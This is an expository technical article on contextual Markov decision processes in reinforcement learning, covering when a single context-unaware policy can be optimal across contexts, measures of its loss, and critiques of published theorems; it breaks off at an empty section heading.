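# When one policy can serve many goals without knowing which goal applies

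## Contexts, policies and how performance is compared

A contextual Markov decision process (CMDP) is a family of decision problems that share the same states and actions but differ in one variable, the context, which sets the goal or the effects of the actions. CMDPs come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error. Researchers use them for agents that face more than one version of a task, such as a robot whose load changes from day to day or a website whose visitors differ in age and location. Sometimes a single fixed behaviour does well in every version, but sometimes none can, because a move that helps in one version does harm in another. Much of the theory concerns when a single behaviour is enough, and how much return it loses when it is not.

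### A grid with a goal on the left or the right

An agent moves around an empty grid. Each cell is a *state* $s$, and in each cell the agent can take one of four *actions* $a$: left, right, up or down. The *transition function* $T(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. On this grid every step succeeds, so the probabilities are all 0 or 1. The *reward function* $R$ is 1 when the agent enters the goal cell, which ends the episode, and 0 for any other step. A reward received on step $n$ is multiplied by $\gamma^n$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. (Many texts start the count at $\gamma^0$, which would multiply every figure below by the same constant.) These five components make up a Markov decision process, or MDP.

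A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions; in its simplest form, it assigns one action to each state. The *return* is the discounted sum of the rewards in an episode, and the *value* $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average return from following the policy starting at $s$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the goal two cells to the right, a policy that goes straight there has a value of $0.9^2 = 0.81$, while one that takes twelve steps has a value of about 0.28.

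The goal may be on the right in some episodes and on the left in others. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) uses an empty grid like this to explain what a context is. The goal's position determines which steps bring the agent closer to its reward, while the grid and the way the agent moves stay the same.

### The contextual model

The formal definition goes back to Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. A CMDP is a tuple

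$$(\mathcal{C}, \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{M}(c)),$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of contexts, $\mathcal{S}$ the set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions, and $\mathcal{M}$ a function that maps each context $c$ to an ordinary MDP,

$$\mathcal{M}(c) = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, p^c(s' \mid s,a), r^c(s), \rho^c).$$

Each context has its own transition probabilities $p^c$, reward $r^c$ and distribution $\rho^c$ over starting states. On the grid, $\mathcal{C} = \{\text{left}, \text{right}\}$, and only the reward differs. Hallak and colleagues summed rewards over an episode of finite length. Most later papers add a discount factor to the tuple, and many also add a probability $p(c)$ for each context. The 2015 paper deliberately left out $p(c)$ and let the environment pick the context at random, adversarially or in any other way. Scoring a policy by its average over contexts requires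 the context probabilities, but scoring it by its worst case does not.

A context can change the reward, the dynamics (the effect of the actions), or both. The two goals on the grid are a reward context. In a dynamics context, the goal could always be on the right, but in some episodes the controls are reversed, so that the command "right" moves the agent left. Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, call this actuator inversion. Experiments mostly vary the dynamics. CARL, a benchmark library from Benjamins and colleagues, has 145 adjustable context features, of which 99% affect the dynamics and only 4% affect the reward. Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, also hold the reward fixed in their experiments, although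 their theorem is about goals in different places.

The context can be merged into the state, so that the agent's situation is described as, for example, "third cell, goal on the left". *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines a CMDP this way. The full state is the pair $(s,c)$, and the probability of moving from $(s,c)$ to $(s',c')$ is zero whenever $c' \neq c$. Hallak and colleagues object to the merger because no action leads from one context to another. The merged problem therefore consists of unconnected pieces, and a learner that treats them as one large MDP has a harder time generalising. Giving each context its own set of transition probabilities is more compact.

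The other reason is timescale. Beukman and colleagues point out that a walking robot's joint angles change with every action, while the friction of the floor and the weight of the cargo persist. This distinction is not always sharp. A joint may stiffen over months of poor maintenance, and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, describes a robot that steps off a paved path onto grass to let a pedestrian pass, which abruptly changes the friction mid-episode. Biedenkapp would also count a robot's battery charge as context, even though the robot's own actions drain it. The standard CMDP excludes such cases by holding the context fixed throughout each episode.

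Papers use the word "context" in different ways. In *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016), it means whatever the agent observes at each step, which is closer to what others call a state. In *Minimax PAC Bounds for Learning in Exogenous Contextual MDPs* (2026), contexts arrive as independent random draws instead of lasting for the episode. Results from these settings do not automatically apply when the context stays fixed throughout an episode.

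### Policies that ignore, receive or infer the context

A *context-unaware* policy $\pi(s)$, which Benjamins and Biedenkapp call "context-oblivious", receives only the state. In the starting cell, it must do the same thing whether the goal is on the left or the right. If the two goals require different steps there, the literature calls the cell a conflict state. A *context-aware* policy $\pi(s,c)$ also receives the true context, so on the grid it walks to the correct goal.

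A *context-inferring* policy works out the context from what has happened so far in the episode. On the grid, it might try the right-hand cell, find no reward there and turn round. Because the context is hidden, the task is partially observed. According to *MATE* (2026), the best policy for such a task is in general a function of the current state and the posterior belief, which is the probability of each context given all the transitions so far. Practical systems approximate this belief. Benad and colleagues' system feeds a sliding window of recent states, actions and state changes into a neural network, which compresses them into a short vector that stands in for the context.

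Benad and colleagues define a context-unaware policy as one without access to the history, yet their results list Amago as "context-unaware" even though its recurrent network retains information from earlier steps. Amago isn't given the context explicitly, but it can infer much of it from those steps. Here, "context-unaware" means a policy that sees only the current state, unless memory is explicitly mentioned.

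### Training in some contexts, testing in others

The usual way to produce a context-unaware policy is *domain randomisation*. At the start of each training episode the simulator draws new parameters, say a mass and a friction coefficient, and the learner adjusts one policy to do well over the whole run of draws without receiving the parameters. *Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots* (2023) states the objective as a double average, over contexts and over what happens within each episode:

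$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi,c}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]\Big].$$

Domain randomisation therefore aims at the average and gives no special protection to a rare context in which the policy does badly.

Researchers typically judge a trained policy by *zero-shot generalisation*, its performance in contexts that did not occur in training, with no further training allowed. For example, in the protocol that Kirk and colleagues describe for Procgen, a suite of video games with machine-generated levels, an agent trains on 200 fixed levels of a game for 25 million steps and then plays levels from the full range. The policy can still adapt within an episode, because Kirk and colleagues let it depend on everything it has observed in that episode. They also define a *generalisation gap*, the average return on the training contexts minus that on the test contexts. The gap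 alone is not enough to judge a policy, because a policy that acts at random does about equally badly in both sets of contexts and so has a gap near zero.

A context-unaware policy may get a low zero-shot score in a new context because no such policy could do well there, or because training did not find one that could. The theory distinguishes these two causes, but the score alone does not show which one applies.

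### Measuring the loss

How much return does a policy lose, on average or at worst, because it does not receive the context? The answer depends on the yardstick. Write $V_c^{\pi}$ for the value of policy $\pi$ in context $c$ from the starting state, and $V_c^{*}$ for the best value that any policy could attain in that context. A bar denotes the average over contexts, weighted by $p(c)$. Four measures recur:

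- Average return: $\bar V^{\pi} = \sum_c p(c)\,V_c^{\pi}$.
- Optimality gap, from Benjamins and colleagues: $\bar V^{*} - \bar V^{\pi}$.
- Optimality ratio, from Beukman and colleagues: $\alpha^{\pi} = \bar V^{\pi} / \bar V^{*}$.
- Worst-case regret: $\max_c\,(V_c^{*} - V_c^{\pi})$.

The difference $V_c^{*} - V_c^{\pi}$ inside the last formula is the *regret* in context $c$, so the optimality gap is simply the average regret.

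A small example shows that the choice matters. One possible goal is two cells to the right of the start and the other is six cells to the left. The goal is on the left in 80% of episodes, and $\gamma$ is still 0.9. Two context-unaware policies differ in which of these cells they visit first, and each goes on to the other cell if the episode has not ended. A policy without memory takes the same action every time it is in a given cell, so it cannot retrace its steps. Both policies must therefore cross to the other side along the neighbouring row, which adds two steps. The left-first policy reaches the second possible goal after 16 steps and the right-first policy after 12.

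| | Left first | Right first |
|---|---|---|
| Return, goal on the left (80%) | $0.9^{6} = 0.531$ | $0.9^{12} = 0.282$ |
| Return, goal on the right (20%) | $0.9^{16} = 0.185$ | $0.9^{2} = 0.810$ |
| Average return | 0.462 | 0.388 |
| Optimality gap | 0.125 | 0.199 |
| Optimality ratio | 0.787 | 0.661 |
| Worst-case regret | 0.625 | 0.249 |

A context-aware policy would average 0.587. The left-first policy is better on average return, gap and ratio, but much worse on worst-case regret, because in one episode out of five it loses most of a reward that was two steps away. Domain randomisation optimises average return, so it would still favour the left-first policy.

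Average return, gap and ratio always rank policies in the same order within one family of tasks, because $\bar V^{*}$ is constant there. For comparisons across different tasks, where the three measures can disagree, Beukman and colleagues prefer the ratio because the gap depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. If the reward for reaching the goal is 100 instead of 1, the gap of the left-first policy grows from 0.125 to 12.5 while its ratio stays at 0.787, even though its behaviour is the same.

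The ratio can mislead when returns are negative. This problem does not arise in the setting of Beukman and colleagues, where every reward is 0 or 1, but some tasks in CARL subtract a point for every step. If the best attainable average is −10 and a policy averages −20, the ratio is 2, which wrongly suggests that the policy did better than the best attainable. Benad and colleagues instead fix a lower and an upper bound on the return in each environment, rescale returns by those bounds, and then take the worst-case regret. This method handles negative rewards, but the result depends on the chosen bounds.

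Worst-case regret also discards a lot of information. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes a family of tasks that contains T-shaped mazes, in which the agent cannot tell which arm holds the goal, and ordinary mazes that it could learn to solve. Even the best policy has a regret of 1.0 on the T-shaped mazes, while regret on the ordinary ones never exceeds 0.9. A policy that solves all the ordinary mazes can therefore have the same worst-case regret as one that solves none of them.

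Whether an agent is trained for average or worst-case performance can affect which goal it pursues. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies policies that learn a proxy for the intended goal because the two coincide in most training tasks. The paper proves that approximately maximising average return can still produce such a policy, but approximately minimising worst-case expected regret cannot. In its grid-world experiments, domain randomisation produced policies that pursued the proxy. Regret-based training methods were more robust, although they did not always find the policy predicted by the theory.

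All the measures except average return need $V_c^{*}$, which nobody knows exactly outside toy problems. Benjamins and colleagues suggest training a separate specialist agent in each context and using its return as an estimate. If a specialist falls short of the true optimum, the estimated gap is too small. $V_c^{*}$ is also a severe benchmark for policies that have to infer the context. Hallak and colleagues use "regret" to mean the total shortfall over many episodes against an all-knowing agent. They observe that every new episode brings some loss until the learner has identified the context, so regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

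## Why only a policy that sees the context is sure to be optimal

A context-unaware policy loses nothing if it reaches the best attainable value $V_c^{*}$ in every context. Benjamins and colleagues ask when such a policy exists and answer with a definition, a proposition about two contexts and a theorem. They present the result as confirming that, as in other partially observed problems, an agent that sees more can do better. However, the proofs are only sketches, and they don't account for states with several equally good actions or for agents that never visit the states where the best action depends on the context.

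### Optimal in every context

Under Definition 1, a policy $\pi^{*}$ is optimal for a CMDP if and only if it maximises the expected return in each context separately:

$$\pi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi} V_c^{\pi} \quad \text{for every context } c.$$

Such a policy has zero regret in every context. If every context has a positive probability, this is equivalent to having an optimality gap of zero, because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only when all of them are zero.

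Having the best average return is a weaker requirement than Definition 1. The left-first policy on the grid has a better average return than its rival but fails Definition 1 because it is far from optimal when the goal is on the right. Benjamins and colleagues note that some CMDPs have no policy that satisfies the definition.

### One decision, three contexts

Their example has three states. From the starting state, the agent takes action $a_0$ or $a_1$, moves to state $S_1$ or $S_2$, and receives the reward there. In context 1, $a_0$ leads to $S_1$, where the reward is 10. Context 2 changes the transitions so that $a_0$ leads to $S_2$, where the reward is 1, while the reward in $S_1$ is still 10. Context 3 keeps the transitions of context 1 but changes the reward in $S_1$ to 1. Suppose that $a_1$ always leads to the other state, and that in every context one state has a reward of 10 and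 the other has a reward of 1. The undiscounted returns are then as follows.

| | Always $a_0$ | Always $a_1$ | Context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Context 2 (other transitions) | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Context 3 (other rewards) | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Average, contexts equally likely | 4 | 7 | 10 |

The better fixed action earns 7 on average, so its optimality gap is 3 and its ratio is 0.7. Each fixed action has a worst-case regret of 9. Memory would not help here, because the agent makes its only decision before it has seen anything happen.

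The loss depends on how often each context occurs. If context 1 has probability $p$, then $a_0$ averages $1+9p$ and $a_1$ averages $10-9p$, so the better of the two falls short of 10 by $9\min(p,1-p)$. The loss is 3 when $p$ is one third but 0.09 when $p$ is 1%. In both cases, no context-unaware policy is optimal in the sense of Definition 1.

A policy can earn 10 every time without knowing the whole context. Action $a_1$ is best in both contexts 2 and 3, so the policy only needs to know whether it is in context 1. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) calls a summary of the context *observation sufficient* if it preserves everything useful for prediction, and *control sufficient* if it preserves what matters for decisions. A signal that merges contexts 2 and 3 is control sufficient but not observation sufficient, because the agent could not use it to predict whether $a_1$ leads to $S_1$ or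 $S_2$.

### The proposition and the theorem

Proposition 1 concerns a CMDP with exactly two contexts. Either the contexts share an optimal policy, or there is at least one conflict state, where the optimal policy differs between them.

The proof starts with an optimal policy for context 1 and extends it to context 2 where possible, one state at a time. If a state occurs in both contexts and the policy's action is optimal in both, the action stays the same. If a state occurs only in context 2, the policy has no action for it yet, so the proof assigns the best action for context 2, which doesn't affect context 1. The remaining case is a conflict, where a state occurs in both contexts but the policy's action is optimal only in context 1. If there are no conflicts, the extended policy is optimal in both contexts.

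Theorem 1 then covers CMDPs in general: an optimal policy is only guaranteed to exist if the policy is conditioned on the context. One half of the proof is a construction. Each context on its own is an ordinary MDP and so has an optimal policy $\pi_c^{*}$. A context-aware policy can look up the right one,

$$\pi^{*}(s,c) = \pi_c^{*}(s),$$

and is then optimal everywhere.

The other half needs only one CMDP in which no context-unaware policy is optimal in every context. Any CMDP with two contexts that share no optimal policy will do. Biedenkapp, one of the theorem's authors, gives a small example with a single state. The context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. Whichever action the agent settles on, it earns nothing in one of the two contexts.

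Biedenkapp uses this example to argue for choosing the training contexts for domain randomisation carefully, often with a curriculum that controls which ones the agent trains on and when. This may produce a better compromise, but it cannot remove the conflict, because no order of training makes one action right for both contexts.

Benjamins and colleagues prove the theorem for deterministic policies and remark that the argument also covers policies that choose at random. A random choice is optimal only if every action it might select is optimal. So at a conflict the agent cannot avoid, the policy might select an action that is wrong in at least one context. Randomness can still reduce the worst-case regret.

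The word "guaranteed" is essential to the theorem. In a summary on their research group's website, Benjamins and colleagues write that "without adding context we cannot achieve optimal performance". That is true of some CMDPs, such as the three-state example, but not all, since Proposition 1 explicitly allows for a common optimal policy. *Minimax PAC Bounds for Learning in Exogenous Contextual MDPs* considers a setting where a new context arrives at every step, and it also assumes that a policy that ignores the context is suboptimal. That assumption fails if the same action is best under every context.

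### Several optimal actions in one state

The proof of Proposition 1 uses one optimal policy for context 1 and checks whether its actions are also optimal in context 2. When a state has several optimal actions, this check can indicate a conflict that does not exist. Suppose the goal is one cell up and one cell to the right of the start in context 1, and one cell to the right in context 2. In context 1, the agent can reach the goal in two steps by going either up then right or right then up. Checking the policy that goes up first gives a conflict in the starting cell, because "up" is not optimal in context 2. But the policy "right, then up" is optimal in both contexts, since in context 2 the agent reaches the goal on its first step and the episode ends.

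We can fix this by comparing sets of actions. Let $A_c(s)$ be the set of all actions that are optimal in state $s$ and context $c$. A state that occurs in several contexts is a conflict state if no action is optimal in all of them. In the example, the sets for the starting cell are {up, right} and {right}. Both contain "right", so the starting cell is not a conflict state.

Sets also show why the result for two contexts cannot be extended to three by applying it to each pair. Suppose the agent acts once, in a single state with actions $a$, $b$ and $c$, and earns 1 for an optimal action and 0 for any other.

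| | Optimal actions | Also optimal in |
|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | $\{a,b\}$ | $b$ in context 2, $a$ in context 3 |
| Context 2 | $\{b,c\}$ | $b$ in context 1, $c$ in context 3 |
| Context 3 | $\{a,c\}$ | $a$ in context 1, $c$ in context 2 |

Every pair of the three contexts has a common optimal policy, so applying Proposition 1 to each pair reveals no conflict. But no action is optimal in all three. A context-unaware policy that always takes the same action succeeds in two of the three contexts, while a context-aware policy succeeds in all of them.

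A larger group of contexts can also lack a shared optimal action even when every smaller subset has one. Suppose there are $n$ contexts and $n$ actions, and action $i$ is optimal in every context except context $i$, where its regret is 1. Any $n-1$ contexts then share an optimal action, namely the one that fails in the remaining context, but no action is optimal in all $n$. If the contexts are equally likely, a fixed action has average regret $1/n$, which becomes negligible as $n$ grows, but its worst-case regret remains 1.

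Theorem 1 still holds, because it needs only one CMDP without a common optimal policy. The condition used in its proof, that two contexts share no optimal policy, is sufficient for failure but not necessary. In the three-action example, every two contexts share an optimal policy, yet no policy is optimal in all of them.

Pairwise comparisons also appear in work on agents that must infer the context. *C-IDS* (2026) calls two contexts $\epsilon$-policy invariant when their optimal policies meet a closeness condition with tolerance $\epsilon$. It assumes that the set contains no such pair, and removes one of the two contexts if it does. Removal would be unsafe if the condition were only that two contexts share an optimal policy. In the three-action example, context 2 could then be removed because it shares $b$ with context 1, and context 3 because it shares $a$ with context 1. Only context 1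 would remain, and its optimal actions are $a$, which fails in context 2, and $b$, which fails in context 3.

Comparing an agent's choices under different goals is a good practical test of whether it uses the goal. *EVOKE* (2026) assembles 812 pairs of goals from games that its agents had not trained on. Within each pair, the state, history and available actions are identical, but no action makes progress on both goals. The agent gets a pair right only if its top-ranked action under each goal makes progress on that goal. A policy that ignored the goal would rank the actions the same way both times, even if it remembered the history, so it would get every pair wrong.

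### Conflicts the agent never meets

A conflict state does not by itself rule out a common optimal policy, because the agent may be able to avoid it without losing reward. Suppose the agent can leave the starting room through a door and collect a reward of 10 in either context, or enter a side room with two buttons. The left button gives 1 in context 1, and the right button gives 1 in context 2. The side room is a conflict state, because the agent can reach it in both contexts and needs a different button in each. But leaving through the door is optimal in both contexts.

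*Optimism in Face of a Context* (2022) uses two standards of optimality, which differ in the starting states they cover. For a single MDP, an optimal policy must be the best one from every state. For a CMDP, a context-dependent policy only has to attain the highest value from the starting state in each context. No context-unaware policy meets the stricter standard in the side room, but the policy that leaves through the door meets the weaker one. The weaker standard applies here because Definition 1 is about the return of an episode.

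Looking only at the states that optimal policies visit is not enough, because there may be several optimal policies that take different routes. If the reward for the correct button made the side room exactly as good as the door, some optimal policies for each context would enter the room and others would not. Only those that stay out could be optimal in both contexts.

The accurate test therefore follows the candidate policy itself. Let $\Delta_c(s,a)$ be the value an agent loses in context $c$ by taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. It is zero if $a$ is in $A_c(s)$ and positive otherwise. Expanding the value one step at a time gives

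$$V_c^{*} - V_c^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,c}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t}\, \Delta_c\big(s_t, \pi(s_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the state that policy $\pi$ has reached after $t$ steps. Every term is at least zero, so the regret vanishes only if all of them do. A context-unaware policy is thus optimal in every context exactly when, in each context, it takes an optimal action in every state that it reaches there. States that it never reaches contribute nothing.

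Sometimes an agent can avoid a conflict between objectives only by giving up reward. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree-Search* (Painter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) describes a planning problem with two objectives, which becomes a CMDP if the context determines which objective counts. One first action earns 4 on the second objective and nothing on the first, and another does the reverse. A third leads to a state where the agent can earn 6 on either objective but not on both. The third action is best whichever objective counts, so the objectives do not conflict until the next step, when the agent must choose between them.

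A context-aware policy earns 6 in both contexts. If the contexts are equally likely, a context-unaware policy that opens with the third action averages 3, because it must always pick the same objective afterwards. Opening with either of the other actions avoids this conflict but averages only 2. Someone who inspected only the starting state would have no reason to expect any loss.

### When there is no conflict

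A family of tasks can be free of conflict because one action is optimal in all contexts. For example, if the goal is either two or six cells to the right of the start, moving right is optimal in both contexts because the route to the far goal passes through the near one.

A single policy can also act correctly without seeing the context if the contexts lead through different states. For example, a robot may start in the kitchen in one context and in the garage in the other. If its routes never meet, each state occurs in only one context, so the policy can choose the right action from the state alone.

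The observation may also reveal the context. If an arrow on the floor of the grid pointed to the goal, the starting cell would look different in the two contexts, and a policy that sees the floor could act differently in each. Formally, the arrow is part of the state, so this is another case of contexts with separate states. Biedenkapp notes that an agent may observe relevant context implicitly even without receiving it explicitly. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that much generalisation in reinforcement learning works this way, but do not consider it a reliable way to avoid conflicts. In their Super Mario environment, an agent that saw only the screen nearly matched a context-aware agent on the training levels but fell behind on new ones.

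### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 doesn't quantify the loss. If the rewards in the three-state example were 10 and 9.99 instead of 10 and 1, the conflict would remain, but no policy could lose more than 0.01. At the other extreme, Benjamins and colleagues assert that a context-unaware policy may perform arbitrarily poorly, though they don't give an example. One simple example has $n$ equally likely contexts, each giving a reward of 1 for its own action and 0 for all others. A fixed action then averages $1/n$, while a context-aware policy always gets 1. Beukman and colleagues prove a comparable result for goals in different places.

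Benjamins and colleagues also expect the optimality gap to grow as the distribution of contexts broadens and as small changes in the context affect transitions and rewards more. They call this an intuition and leave the formal assessment of the gap open. It is plausible for many physical parameters, but breadth alone does not determine the gap. Goals anywhere from one to a hundred cells to the right cause no loss, whereas a goal one cell to the left conflicts with a goal one cell to the right. A broader distribution can even reduce the gap. In the three-state example, adding any context in which $a_1$ is best makes context 1 rarer and so lowers the average loss.

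Benad and colleagues call a set of contexts *non-overlapping* if there is some $\epsilon > 0$ such that every context-unaware policy has a normalised regret of at least $\epsilon$ in at least one context. With finitely many states and actions, this covers every case in which no context-unaware policy is optimal, because regret varies continuously with the policy and so cannot get arbitrarily close to zero unless some policy reaches it. But $\epsilon$ may be tiny, so the definition also includes conflicts too small to notice in practice. Benad and colleagues call the definition conceptual, and they label their test environments partly by how well strong context-unaware agents perform in them.

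An agent may be unable to find a common optimal policy even when one exists. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) study environments that have very similar transitions and rewards and share an optimal policy. They prove that, in the worst case, learning a policy that generalises across these environments takes an intractably large number of samples, even if each environment is easy to solve separately and the agent can query a simulator at will. They also prove that a stronger similarity condition is sufficient for efficient generalisation.

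## Goals far apart: what a context-unaware policy loses

Beukman and colleagues consider tasks in which the context is the location of a goal. For $N$ goals that lie far apart, part (i) of their Theorem A.5 gives an upper bound on the share of the attainable return that a deterministic context-unaware policy can earn. This bound falls towards $1/N$ as the goals move further apart. They say informally that such a policy will "perform arbitrarily poorly on average", but the theorem supports this only when there are many goals. With two goals, the best context-unaware policy always earns at least half as much as a context-aware one.

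### One path through all the goals

The theorem assumes that the agent moves through open space and covers a distance $D$ with each step (Assumption A.1). The context is a point in this space. It is the centre of a goal disc with radius $\bar\tau = \tau D$, so the agent needs $\tau$ steps to get from the edge of the disc to its centre. As on the grid, the agent receives a reward of 1 only when it enters the goal, which ends the episode. Passing through the discs of other contexts has no effect.

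Until the episode ends, nothing that the agent observes depends on the context. A deterministic context-unaware policy therefore traces the same path in every context, and the context only determines where on that path the episode stops. If the path first enters disc $i$ at step $t_i$, the return in context $i$ is $\gamma^{t_i}$, or zero if the path never gets there. With $N$ equally likely goals, the average return is

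$$\bar V^{\pi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma^{t_i}.$$

Now suppose that the agent starts $\beta$ steps away from every disc. A context-aware policy walks straight to the right one and earns $\gamma^{\beta}$ in every context. A context-unaware policy also needs at least $\beta$ steps to reach its first disc. If it then takes at least $d$ steps to get from one disc to the next, it cannot reach the second disc before step $\beta + d$, the third before step $\beta + 2d$, or the $i$-th before step $\beta + (i-1)d$. Its average return is therefore at most

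$$\frac{\gamma^{\beta}}{N}\left(1+\gamma^{d}+\gamma^{2d}+\dots+\gamma^{(N-1)d}\right).$$

Summing this geometric series and dividing by $\gamma^{\beta}$ gives the theorem's bound on the optimality ratio:

$$\alpha^{\pi} \le \frac{1}{N}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{Nd}}{1-\gamma^{d}}.$$

The distance to the first goal cancels out. The bound also holds for a policy that skips some of the goals, since it earns zero in those contexts. As $d$ grows, $\gamma^{d}$ approaches zero and the bound tends to $1/N$. For large $d$, the policy earns a full return in the context whose goal it visits first and almost nothing in the others.

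### Distance alone does not bring the ratio to zero

For $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound takes these values:

| Number of goals | 5 steps apart | 50 steps apart | 500 steps apart | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Moving four goals from 50 to 500 steps apart lowers the bound from 0.55 to 0.25, but moving them even further apart has almost no effect. Only adding more goals brings the ratio close to zero. Distance lowers the bound by lengthening the tour of the goals. The geometric series cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma^{d})$, which is about 20 for goals 5 steps apart and 2.5 for goals 50 steps apart. Once the tour is long enough for the series to approach that limit, each additional goal adds hardly any return and so lowers the average.

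The ratio of the best context-unaware policy cannot fall below $1/N$, and this holds well beyond goal discs. The contributions $p(c)V_c^{*}$ of the $N$ contexts add up to $\bar V^{*}$, so the largest of them is at least $\bar V^{*}/N$. A context-unaware policy can secure that contribution by always following the optimal policy for that one context. Whatever it earns in the other contexts comes on top, as long as returns are never negative. (Penalties remove this floor, even with two goals.)

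A context-unaware policy can perform "arbitrarily poorly" in a single context. In the context whose goal it reaches last, it earns at most a share $\gamma^{(N-1)d}$ of the attainable return, which is less than 1% for two goals 500 steps apart. Averaging over contexts obscures this loss because the policy loses nothing in the context whose goal it reaches first.

The ratio also doesn't show how small even the best possible return is when goals are far apart. Suppose four very small goals lie at the corners of a square and the agent starts in the middle. Moving the goals farther apart also moves them farther from the start, which lowers the return of every policy.

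| | Sides of 50 steps | Sides of 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware average return | 0.70 | 0.029 |
| Best context-unaware average return | 0.38 | 0.007 |
| Optimality ratio | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Optimality gap | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Worst-case regret of the same policy | 0.55 | 0.03 |

The missing context matters more in the large square when measured by the ratio, but far less when measured by the gap and the worst-case regret. The choice of measure therefore affects comparisons between papers. The large square would come much closer to counting as a set of contexts that one policy can handle under the normalised regret that Benad and colleagues use, with return bounds of 0 and 1, because its returns are all small.

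### From centre to centre or from edge to edge

The derivation only works if $d$ is the smallest number of steps between entering one disc and entering the next. Beukman and colleagues instead define their distance, $d_{\min}$, as the number of steps between the two closest centres. But an agent can enter a disc at the edge, find that the episode continues, and turn at once towards the edge of the next disc without visiting either centre. In a footnote, Beukman and colleagues point out that discs whose centres are $4\bar\tau$ apart have edges only $2\bar\tau$ apart, but the arrival times in their proof still use the distance between centres.

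As a result, some policies do better than the published bound allows. For example, suppose an agent starts halfway between two discs, each with a radius of 10 steps, whose centres are 50 steps apart. It enters one disc after 16 steps, then comes back along a slightly different line, as on the grid, and enters the other disc 32 steps later. Its optimality ratio is $(1+0.99^{32})/2 \approx 0.86$, whereas the published formula with $d_{\min}=50$ gives a maximum of 0.80.

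The repair is to subtract one radius at each end. With $g = d_{\min} - 2\tau$, the bound becomes

$$\alpha^{\pi} \le \frac{1}{N}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{Ng}}{1-\gamma^{g}}.$$

In the example, $g$ is 30 and the corrected maximum is 0.87, just above what the policy achieves. For four discs of the same size with centres 50 steps apart, the correction raises the bound from 0.55 to 0.67. With centres 500 steps apart, it makes no visible difference to the bound of 0.25. The radius stays fixed as the distance grows, so the bound still approaches $1/N$. The first table above remains correct if its distances are measured between edges.

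Two other details of the proof are harmless. It requires the centres to be more than $4\bar\tau$ apart, but the corrected bound holds for any positive gap. Its last line takes the limit as $N \to \infty$, but the theorem takes it as $d_{\min} \to \infty$. If $N$ went to infinity, the bound would tend to zero, not to $1/N$.

### What the choice of starting point does

The proof places the agent at the average of all the goal centres and assumes that every goal is $\beta$ steps away. The bound depends on this extra assumption, which holds when the goals lie at the corners of a regular polygon, such as a square, but not in general.

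Suppose one goal is 10 steps to the left of the start and the other is 300 steps to the right, both measured to the edge. The gap between them is 310 steps, and the formula gives a maximum of 0.52. A policy that goes left first earns 0.904 when the goal is on the left. When the goal is on the right, it arrives after 320 steps and earns 0.040, while a context-aware policy arrives after 300 steps and earns 0.049. Over the two goals together, the ratio of the first policy's reward to the context-aware policy's is 0.99. The 20-step detour hardly matters because the distant goal is worth so little, even to the context-aware policy.

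Theorem A.5(i) shows that, for any number of goals, the bound holds for some arrangement and some starting state. Beukman and colleagues write that it "merely shows the existence of some problems with these properties", but they expect the idea to carry over to more complex settings. The theorem doesn't show that separate goals always cause a large loss, since disjoint goals can still lie on a common route. It also covers only deterministic policies, so policies that randomise or use memory need separate analysis.

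### Ignoring the context turns the task into a search

An agent that doesn't know which goal is the right one has to search for it. If it enters a disc and the episode doesn't end, it can rule that disc out. A context-inferring policy has to track the probability of each context. Here, those probabilities change only when a disc is ruled out, and its probability is then divided among the remaining goals.

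A policy without memory can carry out a search because the agent's position shows which discs it has already tried. The agent always follows the same path, so it can only be between the third disc and the fourth if the first three were wrong. From there, the policy can send it on to the fourth disc without storing anything.

A search for a single goal ends at the first success, so an agent that is still moving has found nothing, and its state needs no record of past successes. Most tasks with several rewards do need such a record. In *Approximation Algorithms for Orienteering and Discounted-Reward TSP*, Blum, Chawla and colleagues (2003) discuss a robot that has to deliver several packages. Each delivery earns a reward only once and the robot then carries on, so the state must include which deliveries it has already made. With $k$ packages, this multiplies the number of states by $2^{k}$.

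The record fails if the agent has to retrace its steps. For example, suppose $N$ dead-end corridors, each one cell wide, lead off a central cell, with a possible goal at the end of each. A policy without memory can't turn back in a corridor, so it searches only one. If the goals are equally likely, its ratio is exactly $1/N$, however short the corridors are.

Blum and colleagues also interpret the discount factor $\gamma$ in a search as the probability that a lost item remains, or a trapped person survives, for one more step. The average return is then the probability that the search succeeds. In the square with sides of 50 steps, a rescuer who knows the right corner arrives in time in 70% of cases, compared with 38% for one who has to try the corners in turn.

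### Unequal odds and the order of visits

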